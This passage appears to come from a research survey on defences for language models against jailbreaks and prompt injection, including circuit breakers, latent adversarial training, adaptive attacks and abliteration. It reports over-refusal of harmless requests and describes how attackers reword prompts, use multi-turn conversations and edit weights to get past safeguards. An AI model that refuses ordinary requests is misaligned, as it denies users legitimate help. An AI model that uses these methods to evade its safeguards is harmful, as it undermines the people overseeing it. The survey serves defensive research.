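A model can also resist jailbreaks by refusing more requests of every kind. Zou and colleagues checked for this on WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and found that circuit breakers raised Llama 3's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2%. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 post from the research group Confirm Labs, used harmless requests from OR-Bench instead and found a rise from 4% to 38.5%.

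OR-Bench is meant to provoke needless refusals, so the two figures don't contradict each other. In the comments on *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, one of the post's authors argues that the model had begun reacting to words like "illegal" without assessing the whole request. A commenter replied that this can't be the whole explanation, since the model also refused a harmful question that used no such word, and harmful questions in French. The testers who attacked the model for Li and colleagues partly support both views. They reported that certain terms triggered the defence and that they could often avoid it by using other words, but they also had to work more slowly and carefully than usual.

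Participants in the same discussion disagreed about what counts as breaking a defence. The post called circuit breakers moderately vulnerable because the fourth target string its author tried had worked. A critic objected that the attack had been tuned and reported on the same single example. The critic wanted to know how much more work an attacker has to do because of the defence, and said that needing four times as many runs per success would be a very strong result. Others replied that a single failure is informative when a defence is meant to stop worst-case attacks.

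Each position seems right about a different claim. One successful prompt is enough to refute the claim that no prompt can get past a defence, but it can't show whether the defence multiplied the effort an attack takes by four or by a thousand. For a deployed model, the size of that increase may matter more than whether any prompt works.

### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training with PGD was the image defence that withstood attacks. Doing the same for text takes a lot of compute because every training step needs a search over tokens. R2D2 is the main example of a model trained this way.

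Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, avoided the token search by attacking the model's internal vectors. Let *f* be the layers below the attack and *g* the layers above it. For each harmful request *x*, the training procedure first looks for the change *δ* that makes a harmful answer most likely:

*δ* = the minimiser of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), harmful answer), with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

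It then adjusts the weights to make the model refuse despite that change:

minimise *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), refusal)

The vectors are continuous, so PGD can find *δ* in a few steps. For Llama 2, the researchers changed the vectors at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, each within its own limit, and only at the prompt's positions. Their full training procedure took nine times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while R2D2's took more than 6,500 times as many.

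An experiment on Llama 3 8B compared the original model, a version with additional refusal training, and a version that combined this training with attacks on both the embeddings and the inner layers. GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 3.9% with additional refusal training and to 0.9% with the combined training. For prefilling, the figures were 48.8%, 13.5% and 6.8%. The combined training lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.5 points. Because it added two kinds of adversarial training together, the comparison doesn't show how much the attacks on the inner layers contributed.

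These rates may even be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that in some conditions most of the replies their automatic grader marked as jailbreaks were false positives. But they also found working jailbreaks by hand. When Li and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training, six automated attacks together succeeded on 10.0% of requests, while human testers succeeded on 75.4%.

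Automated attacks succeeded about equally often against latent adversarial training (10.0%) and circuit breakers (8.3%), but human testers succeeded 24 points more often against latent adversarial training. The ranking changed even more for Cygnet, a proprietary Llama 3 model that combines circuit breakers with other internal controls. Every text attack in its original evaluation scored 0%, but the human testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests. Cygnet had the best results against automated attacks, yet people broke it more easily than the model with circuit breakers alone. Adversarial interpolation similarly fell in the image rankings once researchers stopped relying on PGD.

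Latent adversarial training probably did remove some vulnerability within the range of changes it trained on, but nobody knows which texts fall within that range. A limit of *ε* on a vector at layer 16 doesn't define a set of allowed prompts the way a limit of 8 on a pixel value defines exactly what an image attacker may do. A conversation over several turns could move that vector much further than training did. In the human tests, 92% of the successful HarmBench jailbreaks took more than one turn.

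The study has no human results for undefended Llama 3, so it can't show how much either defence slowed people down. One tester found the model with latent adversarial training harder to break than the ordinary Llama 3, but "not by much". Others thought it was among the hardest models they had worked on.

### When GCG loses its lead

On images, single-step training made the direct attack weaker than a transferred one, and the published results on these language-model defences contain a similar reversal. The comparison attack here is PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request in plain English until the target complies, without using gradients.

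| Version of Llama 3 8B | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Original, in the circuit-breaker study | 44.5% | 18.7% |
| With circuit breakers | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Original, in the latent-training study | 19.7% | 8.9% |
| With additional refusal training | 3.9% | 14.3% |
| With latent adversarial training | 0.9% | 3.3% |

GCG beat PAIR on the original model in both studies but did worse than PAIR after every kind of further training. PAIR also beat GCG against both defences in Li and colleagues' own runs, at 5.4% and 5.8% to GCG's 2.9% each time. The gap was widest on R2D2, where GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time and PAIR 59.9% in Zou and colleagues' tests. ADC+, a better gradient search, also found jailbreaks there where GCG had found none.

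On image classifiers, this would be a standard symptom of masked gradients. With text, another explanation fits at least as well. GCG tries to force a compliant opening with a string of near-gibberish, and all of these training methods penalise harmful compliance directly. PAIR changes what the request appears to be about. Training could therefore make GCG's approach much harder while leaving the gradient perfectly informative about it. The table isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because PAIR differs from GCG in its goal, its prompts and its search. A fairer comparison would be a gradient-free search for a suffix that elicits GCG's own target string. If that search also overtook GCG after training, masking would be the better explanation.

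### Attackers who had read the papers

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some protect against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Besides reinforcement learning, they used a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts and another model grades the results. They also used GCG against one defence.

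| Defence | What it does | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | at least 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts harmful internal states | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains on simulated injections | every case tested |
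| Meta-SecAlign | Trains on preferred and rejected replies | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the task without the user's request and compares | 95% |

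The benchmarks and underlying models differ, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The figures for the four filters come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model.

Most of these defences don't interfere with gradients. Spotlighting, for example, only changes the prompt, and attackers can get around it without using gradients. Their developers made the broader mistake of testing them against a fixed list of old attacks, or against a general-purpose optimiser with a modest compute budget. So the image record's lesson about weak tests applies to language models even where its lesson about gradients doesn't.

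The search attack against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model did not know how the defence works. When the researchers gave it those details, the rate rose to 95%. In the reinforcement-learning attacks, the attacking model always had the method section of the defence's paper.

Nasr and colleagues used GCG only against RPO, where it had a 96% success rate, two points lower than reinforcement learning. They consider gradient attacks on text still too unreliable to recommend, even though their team includes several of the people who built the strongest gradient attacks on images.

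Human attackers took part only in the prompt injection tests. More than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes by trying to trick an AI assistant into actions such as sending an email the user had not asked for. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the people and the search attack attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

That comparison somewhat favours the people, because it combines the attempts of up to several hundred of them but counts only one run of the search, and the researchers saw high variance between runs. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Testing still needs human ingenuity, but much of the gap between the search's 69% and the people's combined 100% could come from the number of attempts.

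### A disguised refusal signal

Defences against adversarial prompts don't help once an attacker has the weights and can edit them. One such edit, called abliteration, removes the refusal direction. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, August 2026) proposes making that direction harder to find and describes its aim as obfuscation.

The method edits the matrices that add their output to the residual stream. If *r* is the refusal direction at one of these matrices and *y* is the matrix's output, the edit changes *y* to

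*y* − (*r* · *y*) *r* + (*r* · *y*) *a*

where *a* is a random vector, the alias. Whatever the matrix used to write along *r*, it now writes along *a*. Truong then corrects the matrices that read from the stream, so that later layers respond to the alias roughly as they did to the original.

The paper measures refusal with a score that is higher when a model is more inclined to refuse.

| Model | Before the weight edit | After it, no defence | After it, with aliases |
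|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.1 | −16.0 | −1.3 |

The defence barely reduced Llama 3's abilities, but it lowered Gemma 2's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56% to 34%. Gemma 2's score after the attack was still negative.

It is hard to judge the defence from the Llama 3 result because the attack had little effect even on the undefended model. That model's score stayed well above zero, whereas the same kind of edit had largely stopped refusals in Arditi and colleagues' tests.

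Truong repeated the search for the refusal direction after applying the defence, so the attacker wasn't using an out-of-date one. But the attack was otherwise unchanged and took no account of the aliases. Truong acknowledges that the paper tests only one attack and that a nonlinear probe or an iterative search might get past the defence.

A more basic reason to expect trouble is that the protected model still refuses, so its later layers must still receive a signal that tells harmful requests from harmless ones. The aliases don't weaken that signal. In Llama 3's settings, a random alias has a length of about 0.025 × √4,096 = 1.6, while the direction it replaces has a length of 1. Each edited matrix has its own alias, so the signal now seems to be spread over many directions, and an attack that removes only one misses most of them. An attacker who knew this would stop looking for a single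 direction. Thermometer encoding and the other obfuscated image defences also left the useful information in place while making the usual method of finding it fail, and attackers broke them by changing the method.

Truong also states that the defence works only if the developer applies it before releasing any weights, because anyone with an unprotected copy can edit that instead.

### Where text and images part ways

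Research on image attacks usually limits how much the attacker can change an image. This limit makes robustness well defined, even if no one can compute it exactly, and gives adversarial training a definite set of changes to cover. Text has no such limit. An attacker can add a suffix, rewrite the request completely, or spread it over ten messages. "Training against the strongest attack" therefore has no clear meaning for a language model, and text defenders may not achieve even the partial success that PGD training had on images.

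Success is also harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. A small change to a picture of a dog leaves it a picture of a dog, so errors are easy to count. Whether a reply is harmful has to be judged, and a strong attack will exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the model's. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked their reported successes by hand. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o often marked replies to automated attacks as successful when they answered only part of the request or had nothing to do with it. Some defences could therefore have held up better against stronger attacks than the reported results suggest, except where people verified those results.

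A short program such as PGD finds adversarial images far better than any person could, but people still beat programs at attacking language models. The image record is therefore too optimistic a guide to automated testing on text. AutoAttack takes little compute and comes fairly close to measuring the true robustness of many image models. No comparable test exists for text, so a low automated success rate is weaker evidence of robustness than the same rate on CIFAR-10.

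In another respect, the image record may be too pessimistic about defences for language models. An image classifier gives one answer per image, whereas a language model produces a long reply one token at a time. Zou and colleagues argue that an attacker has to keep control throughout the reply, which gives a defence a chance to intervene at every step. Developers can also monitor the conversation with a separate filter, which no one does for a benchmark classifier. These filters are themselves trained classifiers, though, so attackers can search for inputs that get past the filter and the model at once.

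### How much newer models resist

Newer models are harder to break with the same effort, which is the strongest reason not to read too much into the Llama 2 results. For example, Cakar and colleagues' gradient attacks stopped working on the larger Gemma 3 models at small budgets. Nasr and colleagues' tests include some commercial models from 2025, and the table gives results for prompt injection without added defences. The fixed attack is a standard template, and the search could query the model up to 800 times per scenario.

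| Model | Fixed attack | Search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Meta-SecAlign 70B is Llama 3.3 with extra training against injections, so comparing the first two rows shows the effect of that training. It made the model seven times as safe against the fixed attack. It prevented almost nothing against the search, but the attacker needed between two and three times as many queries.

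The attack failed against GPT-5 Mini in a quarter of the scenarios. Nasr and colleagues believe that it would succeed in most of those too with a larger budget. Several independent runs might work, but longer runs probably would not, because most of the searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

The human competition shows how a model can withstand a fixed number of tries but still fail eventually. In one task without any defence, 28.8% of the entries against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, but only 0.2% to 0.5% of those against GPT-5 Mini. If each entry had an independent 0.2% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 2% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 63% chance in 500. A developer who tests with ten tries and an attacker who makes 500 would therefore probably reach opposite conclusions about the same model, even though both measured correctly.

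All these figures are for prompt injection, and a model that ignores instructions in an email may still comply with a persuasive user's harmful request. For jailbreak defences, Mia and colleagues recommend reporting how much a defence adds to the model's own refusals. Without that baseline, a filter around a cautious model gets credit for blocking requests the model would have refused anyway.

The results for GPT-5 Mini show why the two need separate tests. Adding PromptGuard left the search attack's success rate at 75%. PIGuard lowered it to 49%, but also cut the share of tasks the assistant completed from 72% to 54%. Spotlighting, which only changes the prompt, lowered the attack's success rate to 47% without reducing task completion. Nasr and colleagues conclude that such prompts add no robustness, which fits their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 but not for GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting's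 28-point drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the test covered only 80 scenarios and ran the search once, and the search's results vary between runs.

A filter can also make a system look safer than the model inside it. Mia and colleagues found cases where a defence kept the final reply harmless, but the model's plans, stored memory or tool use had already become unsafe. Blocking the reply may be enough for a chatbot that only returns text, but an assistant that can send emails may act before the filter checks its reply.
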